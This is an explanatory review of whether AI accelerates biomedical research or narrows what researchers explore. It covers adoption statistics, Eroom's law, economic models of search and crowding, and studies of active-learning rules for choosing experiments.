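# AI in biomedical research: does it speed discovery or narrow what is explored?

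## What AI does in biomedical research and how speed and breadth are measured

Biomedical researchers have used pattern-finding software for decades to study gene sequences, microscope images and the structures of molecules. This software became much more capable and general during the 2020s. Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, rank possible drugs, read the literature, propose hypotheses, analyse data and write papers. It is still unclear whether this makes discovery faster and whether it draws researchers towards the same few subjects. People who argue about either question often mean different things by "faster" and "narrower", so both terms need to be defined before the evidence can be assessed.

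A specialised model is an AI system trained for one scientific task. A famous example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose system trained on text that can answer questions, write code and suggest ideas in almost any field. A reasoning model is an LLM with extra training in working through intermediate steps before it answers. A research agent is an LLM that plans and carries out several steps of a study using tools, for example by searching databases, running code or using a specialised model. Some agents also direct robots. In a self-driving laboratory, software picks the experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Ordinary laboratory automation only repeats a script that a person wrote.

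### From question to published result

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) divides a research project, such as testing whether blocking a certain protein would slow lung scarring, into nine tasks. Only one of them, running the experiment, is physical.

The team starts by reading. An agent called PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style scientific articles in about 8 minutes each, while human editors report spending 10 to 40 hours on one. The team then forms a hypothesis. An LLM can list and rank candidate proteins, and AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, which hints at where a drug might attach. An agent can then draft the protocol. The plan next goes to an ethics committee, where approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average and AI so far does little beyond screening and paperwork.

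Automation can also speed up the experiments themselves. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days by handling 16 samples in parallel. But if the lung project needs mice whose scars take weeks to form, automation can't shorten that wait. Data analysis can be much faster with AI. An agent took 5 minutes to pick out the genes whose activity differed between two sets of samples, while two bioinformatics facilities quote 10 to 12 hours for that kind of job. LLMs can help to interpret the results and can write a full draft of the paper. Publication then takes months. A preprint (a paper posted before peer review) waits 199 days on average for formal publication. One study put peer review alone at 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round.

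### How many projects and papers use AI

About one in six projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, involved AI in a substantial way in fiscal year 2025. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, counted 9,363 out of 58,746, or 15.9%. They had an LLM read every title and abstract and include only projects that develop or apply AI, not those that use ordinary statistics. They give no error rate for those labels, so the percentage may not be accurate to a tenth of a percent. Discovery (of drug targets or disease markers, for instance) was a main use in 44% of the AI projects, prediction of risk or outcome in 37%, and combining datasets in 26%, with some overlap. Cancer had the largest share of projects, at 19.4%. While 79.0% of projects were at the research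 or development stage, only 14.7% were putting AI to use in clinics. Nananukul and Kejriwal consider that gap worrying, but a research funder would presumably support far more research and development than clinical use in any technology.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller number for foundation models, which are large pretrained models that users can adapt to many tasks. These include LLMs and many image and protein models. Across all of science, the share of papers that used or customised one rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. In biology, use grew by about 107% a year over the three years to 2023, and most of the models used were built for biology. The team classified the sentences around each citation to see whether a paper had used the model or only mentioned it. Counting citations alone would have overestimated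 adoption by 160%.

The 15.9% and the 1.5% are compatible because they measure different things. Nananukul and Kejriwal counted any machine learning in plans for biomedical work under way. Trišović and colleagues counted one class of model in finished papers from every field, and their data stop in 2024. Neither count would normally include scientists who ask a chatbot to fix code or tidy a paragraph, and surveys of daily use give far higher figures. Trišović and colleagues also found that researchers typically use models three to six years old, so a good part of the evidence on how AI affects science concerns tools well behind the current ones.

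### Four meanings of "faster"

Claims that AI speeds up research are usually about time per task. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications and found two groups, one below 3 and the other above 10 for physical work and above 50 for mental work. Several of the large factors need careful interpretation. The 688 chemistry experiments, for example, work out to be about 40 times faster than a chemist who needs half a day for each, because many ran at once, around the clock. No single reaction went 40 times faster. If a person must check the output afterwards, that time should be counted too.

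"Faster" can also mean more papers per scientist per year. Many studies use this measure because papers are easy to count, but a paper may report something trivial or false.

A third meaning is a shorter project from start to finish. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a simple formula for it:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time.

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that can't be sped up, such as cell growth. If the mental work becomes 100 times faster and the laboratory work doesn't change, the project still takes 12.2 months, which is about three times faster overall. Laboratory work is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the total falls to 3.6 months,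 nearly all of it waiting for the biology. With a more ordinary doubling of speed in both, the project takes 19.5 months.

The hundredfold case is generous because this scheme counts everything outside the laboratory as mental work, including ethics approval and peer review. With a hundredfold speed-up, a 17-week review would take a little over a day. Software alone can't do that; journals and committees would have to work differently.

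Patients and funders want a different kind of speed, with more validated findings and more treatments that work. Validation means testing a prediction or hypothesis by experiment, on independent data or in a clinical trial. This kind of speed is the hardest to measure because the results may come years after the AI was used. It is also the easiest to lose, because AI can speed up earlier steps without speeding up testing. If a laboratory generates ten times as many candidate drug targets but can test no more of them than before, it mainly gets a longer list of untested targets.

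### Three meanings of "narrower"

AI may make researchers' hypotheses more alike. For example, twenty researchers who ask it for ideas about lung scarring might get variations on three themes. This homogenisation can be measured by comparing the proposals directly. A field may also cover fewer topics. Analysts measure this by having a computer place similar texts close together and calculating how widely a batch of papers spreads. One such measure is called knowledge extent. Researchers may also concentrate further on genes and proteins that were already popular, which can be measured by counting papers per gene.

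These measures can give different results. If a hundred laboratories each proposed a quite different experiment on p53, the much-studied tumour-suppressing protein, the field would look varied by the first measure and crowded by the last.

Exploration can narrow without any individual scientist doing worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories each pick a different gene on a hunch, and each gene has a one-in-ten chance of mattering in the disease. On average, the field finds one relevant gene. Now suppose all ten follow the same model's top suggestion, which has a three-in-ten chance of being right. Each laboratory triples its odds, but the expected number of relevant genes found falls from one to 0.3 because all ten are testing the same gene. Breadth is a property of all the choices together, so scientists making their own choices neither see it nor are rewarded for it.

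The toy case depends on every laboratory taking the model's top suggestion. If they also tried suggestions further down its ranked list, much of the loss could disappear. Ten teams working on one gene would also check each other's results, and biomedical research could use more of that checking. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention homogenisation as a possible effect of AI but do not test for it.

### A literature that was already concentrated

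Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and researchers were ignoring most of them well before LLMs arrived. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that the 16% of genes that had been the subject of a publication by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature of 2015. Five per cent of genes accounted for half of all publications.

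Importance explains only part of this gap in attention. The most-studied genes were about three to five times more likely to matter by two genetic measures (whether people tolerate losing the gene, and whether genome-wide studies link it to a trait), but they received about thirteen times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues could also predict how many papers a gene had from just 15 physical and biological properties, such as the gene's length and how abundant its products are, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would mean a perfect match in order). These properties made a gene easy to study with older methods. This is an example of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful rather than where the most valuable answers may lie.

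Researchers still favor well-studied genes when they report genome-wide experiments, even though these experiments test thousands of genes at once, regardless of how well known each one is. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies of gene activity. Together the experiments flagged 18,295 genes, but the studies' titles and abstracts named only 161. Some cut was inevitable because titles are short, but the 161 were far better studied than the rest. Fear of being ignored is a weak reason to avoid less popular genes, because papers on them have tended to collect more citations since 2001, although Richardson and colleagues saw no clear citation effect either way for genome-wide studies. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported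 that researchers studying the new disease were also passing over genes flagged by genome-wide data unless those genes were already well studied.

The most recent long-run figures show little change in how unevenly publications are spread across human proteins. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income, where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 that one person has it all. For publications per human protein, it was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022, while countries with very unequal incomes score around 0.6. A protein's publication total in 2013 predicted its gain over the following years with a rank correlation of 0.94.

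Habit only partly explains the skew. In *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) confirmed the skew and found that genes from the less-studied half of the list tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues. Such genes may still be important, but they are harder to study in mice or standard cell cultures, which may be why researchers avoid them.

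Biologists already crowd around famous proteins, so finding that AI users do the same is not enough to show that AI narrows research. A study would need to show that the crowding is worse than it was before, or worse than among comparable researchers without AI.

### Eroom's law

Drug development became less efficient between 1950 and 2010, even as its tools improved. DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and the mass screening of chemicals appeared or became much cheaper, but the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues described the trend in 2012 in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They named it Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. They put the total fall at around 80-fold.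 The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* puts it at roughly a hundredfold, which is what halving every nine years for sixty years comes to. The fall came from a much higher cost per drug, as US approvals ran at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have roughly doubled since.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell still considers the four causes proposed in 2012 broadly right for that period. New drugs must beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators and the public tolerate less risk. Companies responded to problems by spending more. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and brute-force screening improve a molecule's chances of success in patients.

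The last cause is the most relevant to AI. Around 90% of projects fail in people after doing well enough in mice and cell cultures. Scannell argues that the most important factor is predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory test ranks drug candidates in the order that testing them all in patients would. Raising the correlation between test results and results in patients by about 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times more candidates. Scannell therefore warns that AI using data from poor biological models only increases the number of "wrong answers you can generate per second". Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start from good human data and use AI to get more out of it.

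The decline has stopped since 2010, but the evidence that it has reversed is mixed. Scannell describes drugs per billion dollars as flat. The OECD essay reports a modest uptick, partly from drugs for rare diseases, which each have fewer patients. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023, puts the cost of a novel drug above $3.5 billion and finds no sustained turnaround, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the industry's financial return on research spending did improve, from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. But drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease drove that rise, and returns depend on prices and sales as well as on how efficiently companies discover drugs.

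## Theory: why cheaper prediction could widen or narrow the search

Before a laboratory pays for an experiment, someone has to predict whether it will work. AI makes these predictions cheaper and often more accurate. Economists have modelled how scientists would respond, and they reach different conclusions about whether the search for discoveries would widen or narrow. Their conclusions depend largely on whether the model includes rival laboratories and whether scientists in it can learn from each other's results.

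### Ranking candidates before testing them

The simplest case is a single innovator with no rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) treat discovery as a search through combinations, such as the molecules that chemists could build from a set of fragments. If each of 30 fragments can be included or left out, there are more than a billion combinations, far too many to test.

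A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success, q. This model could be a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI system. Each test costs c and a success is worth 1. The innovator's best plan is to rank the candidates by q and test them from the top, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's q is lower than c. If n candidates are worth testing, the chance that the search succeeds is

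1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten candidates each appear to have a 10% chance of success, a test costs 5% of what a success is worth, and testing stops at the first success. All ten are worth testing, and the search succeeds 65% of the time after an average of 6.5 tests. An AI tool then revises these estimates to 50%, 30% and 10% for the top three candidates and about 1.4% for each of the other seven. The expected number of good candidates is unchanged, but only three are now worth testing. The search succeeds 68.5% of the time and takes fewer than two tests on average.

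Even in this favorable case, the innovator never tests seven of the ten candidates. Agrawal and colleagues show that better prediction can raise or lower the number worth testing. It may raise the expected value of some candidates above the cost of a test, or it may rule out so many that the innovator saves money but makes fewer discoveries.

The basic model also assumes that a positive test is always right, but laboratory tests in drug development often give misleading results.

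Two of the extensions favour a wider search. In the first, some successes are worth more than others. Of two candidates with the same expected value, the innovator should first test the one that is less likely to succeed but worth more if it does, because a big win ends the search. In the second, an innovator may test an unlikely candidate because the result will improve later predictions. But other people can use the same data, so the innovator gets only part of the benefit. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect too little exploration unless governments subsidise it.

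Better ranking also makes fast testing more valuable. A company with slow tests runs many at once and pays for all of them, even if one would have been enough. With fast tests, it can run them one at a time and stop at the first success. Without investment in testing, much of the gain from AI may never appear. In a later paper, *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) add that the returns vary by field and by task. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few anomalies to learn from. They also contrast strong design aids such as AlphaFold with the subtler tools that generate questions.

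### Ten laboratories and two questions

When laboratories compete, it matters which questions AI makes easier. Suppose ten laboratories can each work on question A or question B. Answering A is worth 1, and each laboratory that tries has a 0.20 chance of success. Answering B is worth 2, but the chance of success is 0.12. If each laboratory considers only its own prospects, all ten pick B, because its expected value is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, compared with 0.20 for A.

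If the attempts succeed or fail independently and a second answer to the same question adds nothing to the field, ten laboratories working on B produce an expected collective value of 2 × (1 − 0.88¹⁰), or 1.44.

If AI doubles the chance of answering A to 0.40, each laboratory prefers A (0.40 against 0.24), so all ten switch to it. Someone almost certainly answers A, but the expected collective value is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.99, which is about 30% lower than before AI even though every laboratory is more likely to succeed. Five laboratories on each question would have given (1 − 0.6⁵) + 2 × (1 − 0.88⁵), or 1.87.

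If AI instead doubles the chance of answering B, to 0.24, the result reverses. The laboratories stay where they are, and the collective value rises from 1.44 to 1.87 because they are now more likely to answer the more valuable question. They are still just as crowded and would do better by splitting up.

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Where all ten go | Collective value | Value if five work on each |
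|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.12 | B | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| AI helps with A | 0.40 | 0.12 | A | 0.99 | 1.87 |
| AI helps with B | 0.20 | 0.24 | B | 1.87 | 2.17 |

The example is worrying only if AI helps more with the easy, less valuable questions. That could happen if those questions have the most data, but questions with more data aren't always less valuable.

The assumption of independence favors having all ten laboratories work on A. If they all took the same AI system's advice on how to tackle it, they might succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, ten laboratories would be worth no more than one, and the collective value would be 0.40.

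The result also depends on rewards, because here each laboratory gets full credit for its own answer, however many others also find it. If successful laboratories had to split the credit equally, many would leave the crowded question. With A at 0.40 and B at 0.12, five laboratories would end up on each question.

### When a decent lead stops the search

Unlike the ten laboratories, the scientists modeled in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) learn from each other. They choose among projects of low, medium or high value over two rounds, and after the first round everyone sees the value of every project tried. Scientists who pick the same project each get its full value. If they start with no data, all the projects look alike, so the scientists spread out. In the second round they all move to the best project found.

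Now suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project has medium value. A scientist who passes it up for an unknown project probably loses something in the first round, in return for a chance of finding a better project to use in the second. Nobody explores if

M − E > p × (H − M),

where M is the medium value, H the high value, E the average value of an unknown project, and p the chance that an unknown project has high value.

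The paper gives an example with five scientists and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being low-value (worth 0), a 10% chance of being medium (worth 6) and a 20% chance of being high-value (worth 15), so an unknown project is worth 3.6 on average. When data reveal a medium project, a scientist who explores an unknown one instead gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round for an expected gain of only 1.8 in the second. All five scientists therefore choose the medium project in both rounds, earning 12 each and never finding a high-value one. With no data, they would have earned 14.6 each on average, with a 67% chance of finding a high-value project.

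The harm comes from the scientists' incentives, not from the information itself. If one scientist took the medium project and the other four explored, the average would be about 15.4, which is better than with no data. But nobody has a reason to be one of the four, because everyone can use what the others find.

The trap arises only with certain mixes of payoffs. If high-value projects are extremely rare, the group is right not to look for them, and if they are common, scientists look for them anyway. Knowing about a low-value project does little harm because everyone avoids it. Rivalry also weakens the trap, since a known project is less tempting if latecomers get nothing. Hoelzemann and colleagues think rivalry in science is fairly mild, and cite an estimate that follow-on projects get about 79% as many citations as the original projects.

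They also ran the model as a game with 180 participants, recruited through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. When the players knew where a medium-value gem was, they explored far less. Their chance of finding a diamond fell by 56 percentage points, but their earnings fell by only about 5%. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, the drop in the chance of a diamond shrank to about 24 points, and when only one could, it disappeared. The experimenters chose payoffs that should produce the effect, so the game shows that people respond this way under such payoffs, but not how common those payoffs are in real research.

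### Evidence from disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the search for genes behind diseases. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead, and researchers didn't identify the gene that causes the disease, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. A similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

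Two cases could be a coincidence, so the team compared thousands of diseases studied between 1980 and 2019. They used DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. Scores in the top tenth counted as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium. If the best gene found by 2000 was medium, the disease was 10.5 percentage points less likely to get a breakthrough later than if researchers had found only weak genes. It also took about 1.7 years longer. (The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years, that don't match its main table.)

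The delay also appeared among diseases for which researchers eventually found a high-value gene, so it can't be explained only by diseases that may have no such gene. The scoring is a harder problem. A gene's score rises with the number of supporting sources, so it may be high partly because many people have studied the gene.

To get closer to cause and effect, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that researchers tend to start with genes that humans share with mice. For some diseases, more of those shared genes happen to be medium-value, so researchers were more likely to find a decent but wrong lead early. This method gives a much larger drop of 60 points. However, its comparison group includes diseases that already had a breakthrough gene by 2000, which makes the medium group look worse, so the 10.5-point estimate is safer.

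The evidence on rivalry is weaker. The effect was 16.5 points for diseases with few scientists and about 4 points for those with many, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be the same in both groups.

None of this research involved AI. An AI system trained on published papers could narrow the search if it kept recommending respectable, well-documented genes. A tool that covers all genes or proteins evenly would also give researchers information about the neglected ones. Hoelzemann and colleagues mention AlphaFold as an example of such a tool, and some researchers turned to previously neglected proteins after its release.

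### Working close to known ideas or far from them

AI may also change how ambitious each project is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises two 2025 models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. For example, given results for two similar molecules, it might predict how a molecule in between would behave.

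In Gans's models, weak or moderate AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more incremental research. They choose more novel projects only when AI becomes good enough, plausibly because a discovery far from existing knowledge is more valuable if AI can reliably answer the questions that lie between the two. More novelty doesn't always speed up progress, because very capable AI can leave knowledge so sparse that growth slows.

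Bazzichi and colleagues get the opposite order in their model, where companies make discoveries by combining two ideas and choose how different those ideas are. Combining less similar ideas succeeds less often but produces more valuable discoveries. A successful company has a monopoly until the next discovery replaces its product.

AI performs some share of the research tasks and raises the success rate of every combination. It helps distant combinations most, which encourages companies to try them. But it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner. A distant discovery also opens up more opportunities for followers, which attracts still more competitors. A company will therefore choose a more distant combination only if the extra value makes up for both the lower odds and the shorter monopoly.

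In the main simulation, companies become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of the tasks, and then they shift to safer combinations. Knowledge keeps growing faster even then, because small discoveries arrive more often. With other settings, ambition peaks when AI does only 25% of the tasks, and growth starts to slow after about 70%. The team chose these settings to explore the model and did not estimate them from real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts.

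More automation can make companies less ambitious only if distant discoveries open up more opportunities for followers than nearby ones do. Even before the peak, companies usually aim too low from society's point of view because they ignore the benefits to later discoverers. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that companies aim too low whenever a discovery multiplies the stock of knowledge by less than about 2.7, which would cover almost any real discovery.

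Because this model involves monopolies, it describes drug companies better than university laboratories. A university biologist keeps at least some credit for a discovery after someone else makes the next one.

### Monocultures and illusions of understanding

All these economic models assume that scientists know roughly what they are passing up. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that scientists who rely on AI may not know this. It starts with four roles that researchers hope AI will fill. An Oracle reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, a Surrogate generates data in place of people or measurements, a Quant analyses datasets too large for humans, and an Arbiter judges papers and grant proposals.

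AI in each role is meant to make science more productive and more objective, which can tempt scientists to trust it as a colleague with superhuman abilities. This trust is risky because people easily mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. In experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated how much they understood. Scientists might likewise think they understand a disease because they have a model that predicts it well. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

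They call the effect on the whole field a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. In a "monoculture of knowing", the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common and observations of behaviour rarer, because questionnaires are easier to run on a website. Scientists may then have an illusion of exploratory breadth, mistaking the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses there are.

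A "monoculture of knowers" forms when AI replaces people whose training and life experience differ. AI reflects the views of its developers and training data, but scientists may believe that it has no point of view or that it represents everyone's. Messeri and Crockett call this mistaken belief an illusion of objectivity. They fear a science in which "we produce more but understand less".

One reply is that every successful method narrows what researchers study. Biologists concentrated on mice and a few cell lines long before they had LLMs. Messeri and Crockett agree that new tools always carry this risk, but they think it is worse with AI because AI can be used at every stage of research and because people treat it as a colleague.

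AI may also not narrow research any further. Researchers were already ignoring most human genes decades ago, and they had many illusions of their own. A tool that suggested even a few unfamiliar genes might broaden the search. Messeri and Crockett do not compare AI with this record.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that using prediction to find something that works, even without understanding it, may also lead scientists to discover why it works. Many drugs helped patients before anyone knew how they worked. This is a good answer to the worry about depth if scientists still have the time and funding to look for the mechanism.

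Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI. They see little risk in using it for emails or for code the scientist could have written alone, and they recommend teams with varied backgrounds. But they insist that better technology won't solve the problem, because people may trust more convincing systems even more. Their evidence on illusions comes mostly from studies of the general public and students, so it shows how scientists could go wrong but not how often they do. A later study of publications found that the range of topics narrowed, but that alone can't show whether researchers noticed.

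### Predictions that separate the models

Agrawal and colleagues call their main prediction the Hassabis hypothesis, after Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. It holds that access to AI prediction will increase discovery. The gains should be largest where there are too many possibilities to test, the goal is clear, data are plentiful and existing theories predict poorly. Their model also implies fewer tests per success, so a laboratory could examine fewer candidates and still discover more. A shorter list of experiments therefore does not by itself show that AI is harming discovery.

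In the streetlight model, AI's effect on exploration depends on the quality of the target it reveals. Exploration should fall after AI points to a decent but second-rate target, and hardly change after it reveals a bad one. A study that pooled all AI suggestions could miss this difference.

Gans's models and the recombination model predict opposite trends over time. In Gans's models, research in a field becomes more incremental while its AI tools are weak and more novel once they are strong. In the recombination model, companies become more ambitious at first, then less ambitious as AI takes over more of the work. To test these predictions, researchers would have to measure how good the tools are separately from how many tasks they perform, because the two tend to rise together.

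Competition also has opposite effects in the two models. In the streetlight model it spreads scientists across more projects, because latecomers to a crowded project gain less. In the recombination model it makes companies cautious, because rivals soon replace whatever they discover. Both could be right, with competition pushing university geneticists towards neglected genes and drug companies towards safer projects. If so, longer patents should make the companies more ambitious.

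Messeri and Crockett's argument is about what scientists believe, so it can't be tested by counting papers. If they are right, scientists who rely on AI should overestimate how many of the plausible hypotheses they have considered, even when their tools are excellent. Paying them more to explore would then do little good, because they would think they already were.

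## How models choose which experiments are run

In the economists' models, scientists look at AI predictions and then choose which experiments to run. In a growing number of laboratories, software makes much of that choice through a procedure called active learning.

Researchers first train a model on past results, such as which of 10,000 compounds stopped a bacterium from growing. The model then scores every untested compound. A selection rule uses those scores to choose a batch for the laboratory to test. Researchers add the results, including the failures, to the training data for the next round. The same loop can choose which genes to switch off or which proteins to mutate. Some such shortcut is unavoidable because human genes form about 200 million pairs and a trillion triples, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*.

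Two laboratories with the same model and data will run different experiments if their selection rules differ. Much of AI's effect on the breadth of exploration therefore comes from the selection rule, a line or two of code outside the predictive model.

### Greedy choice and the value of doubt

The simplest rule is greedy: test whatever has the highest predicted value. A common alternative is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives extra credit to candidates the model knows little about:

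score = predicted value + k × uncertainty.

The laboratory chooses k, and setting it to zero makes the selection greedy. *Conformational Rank Conditioned Committees for Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Evolution* (2025), a paper on antibody design, estimates the uncertainty by training a committee of models on slightly different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions differ.

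Suppose a laboratory can test one of three compounds. The numbers in this example are invented, and a value of 1 means a compound is as strong as the existing drug.

| Compound | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 0.8 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | **0.86** | 1.10 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.40** |

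The laboratory tests A if it chooses greedily, B if k = 0.8, and C if k = 2. C is probably weak but could plausibly beat the existing drug.

Suppose the library also holds thousands of close chemical relatives of A, all with predictions near 0.80, and the budget covers 500 tests. A greedy loop uses all 500 on A's family. The results improve the predictions for that family, but C has a different structure, so its prediction stays at 0.40. Its true value might be 0.95, and the laboratory would never find out. Nothing in the records would look wrong, because the hit rate (the share of tested candidates that work) would be excellent. With k = 2, the laboratory tests C first. If C doesn't work, the laboratory has used one test, and the rule selects B next.

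If candidates in A's family test poorly, a greedy loop can still move on to C, which reaches the top of the list once the predictions for A's family fall below 0.40. The loop gets stuck when the familiar candidates are fairly good. The trap in the streetlight model arises under the same condition, although here no scientist's incentives are involved.

Zhang and colleagues derive how much one test should improve the predictions for everything still untested. If r is the chance that the tested candidate is a hit, the expected improvement (the drop in average squared error) is

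r(1 − r) × the average of (p₊ − p₋)²,

where p₊ and p₋ are another candidate's chance of being a hit after the test succeeds or fails, and the average runs over all the untested candidates. The first part is 0.25 for a candidate with even odds and about 0.05 for one that is 95% certain to work. A near-certain hit therefore teaches the model about a fifth as much, other things being equal. The second part is large when the result would change many other predictions, so testing a strange molecule that resembles nothing else in the library may teach little too.

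### Hit rates in the laboratory

*Improving Generalizability in Whole-Cell Antibiotic Discovery Through Active Learning* (Serrano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the fuller laboratory tests so far, a search for antibiotics against the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. The team began with results for about 10,400 compounds and a library of 281,459 more, stored on 890 plates. Over eleven rounds and roughly a year and a half, a model ranked the plates and the laboratory screened the top-ranked ones. The ranking rule favored plates with predicted hits, but it also gave credit for hits unlike anything in the training data and for the number of chemical families on the plate.

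On plates the model chose, 1.0% of compounds were hits, five times the 0.2% rate on plates chosen by investigators or at random. The tests used real bacteria, and both sets of plates came from the same library. Because the comparison group mixes expert choices with random ones, the result doesn't show how the model would do against experts alone.

The team then used the final model to search 1.2 million new compounds and tested 73 of the most promising. Eight (11%) worked, which the paper presents as a 53-fold improvement. This figure is much less reliable than the fivefold one because it compares a short list, filtered by several criteria, with whole plates from a different library. The team also didn't test a random sample of the new library to measure how common hits were in it. The variety of the hits is more impressive. The eight compounds contained seven different active substructures,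 and their median similarity to the nearest training compound was only 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical.

DeMeo and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company Cellarity, tested their model's picks against random compounds. The model, DrugReflector, takes a desired change in a cell's gene activity and ranks compounds by how likely they are to cause it. In a search for compounds that push blood stem cells towards making platelets, 21 of 107 highly ranked compounds worked, compared with 1 of 87 random ones. For red blood cells, the figures were 13 of 81 and 1 of 85. They report these results as 17-fold and 13-fold gains. The model almost certainly helped, but the size of each gain is uncertain because only one random compound worked in each search, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio.

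DeMeo and colleagues also fed results back into the platelet search. The next batch produced 22 hits from 85 usable tests, raising the raw hit rate from about 20% to 26%. They claim a further twofold improvement based on a comparison of the top 100 compounds in the old and new rankings. Both are fair descriptions, but the change in the raw hit rate is probably the one a laboratory manager would notice.

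Experts sometimes choose better than software. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), in which an AI agent reanalysed an earlier drug search, reports hit rates of 25.9% for compounds picked by hand and 19.2% for those picked automatically. The hand-picked hits were also stronger. However, the original software may have ranked one group higher than the other, so the difference can't be attributed to the selection method alone. Well-controlled comparisons are still scarce. In their review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik and colleagues describe the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

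### More hits now or a better model later

Laboratories can rarely afford to run the same search under several rules for choosing experiments, so most comparisons of these rules are simulations, or replays in which the software "tests" a compound by looking up its result from an old screen. The comparisons give conflicting results for greedy choice, the rule of always testing the compounds the model ranks highest, partly because they measure success differently.

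*Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression* (Wang, Yelleswarapu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing which drug combinations to test. The goal was to find combinations that make pancreatic cancer cells produce more CXCL9, a protein that attracts immune cells. In simulation, a greedy rule, which picks the combinations predicted to work best, found 1.4 to 1.9 times as many hits as random choice over five rounds. A rule that picked the combinations with the most uncertain predictions found fewer hits, but its model predicted results across the full set of combinations more accurately (an R² of 0.93 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

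Two small rounds of laboratory experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, every combination the greedy rule chose contained the same type of drug, a PI3K inhibitor. Some of the greedy rule's choices also killed cells, which lowered the CXCL9 readings, so the team had to correct for this before comparing the rules. With four combinations per rule in each round, the experiment could confirm a tendency but was too small to measure its size.

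Greedy choice, which means testing the molecules a model rates highest, did far worse in *Query Matters*. Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026) simulated a search through three million molecules for ones that bind the protein BRD4. After 30 rounds of 50 picks, each model selected the 50 molecules it rated best. For the model that had always tested the most uncertain candidates, 37 of the 50 were in the top 1%. The greedy models selected far fewer. Their picks had grown more alike, and their errors on unfamiliar molecules had increased as they gathered more data. When the team scrambled the starting data to remove any useful information, greedy choice found no hits in 30 rounds, while the uncertainty rule still reached 40%.

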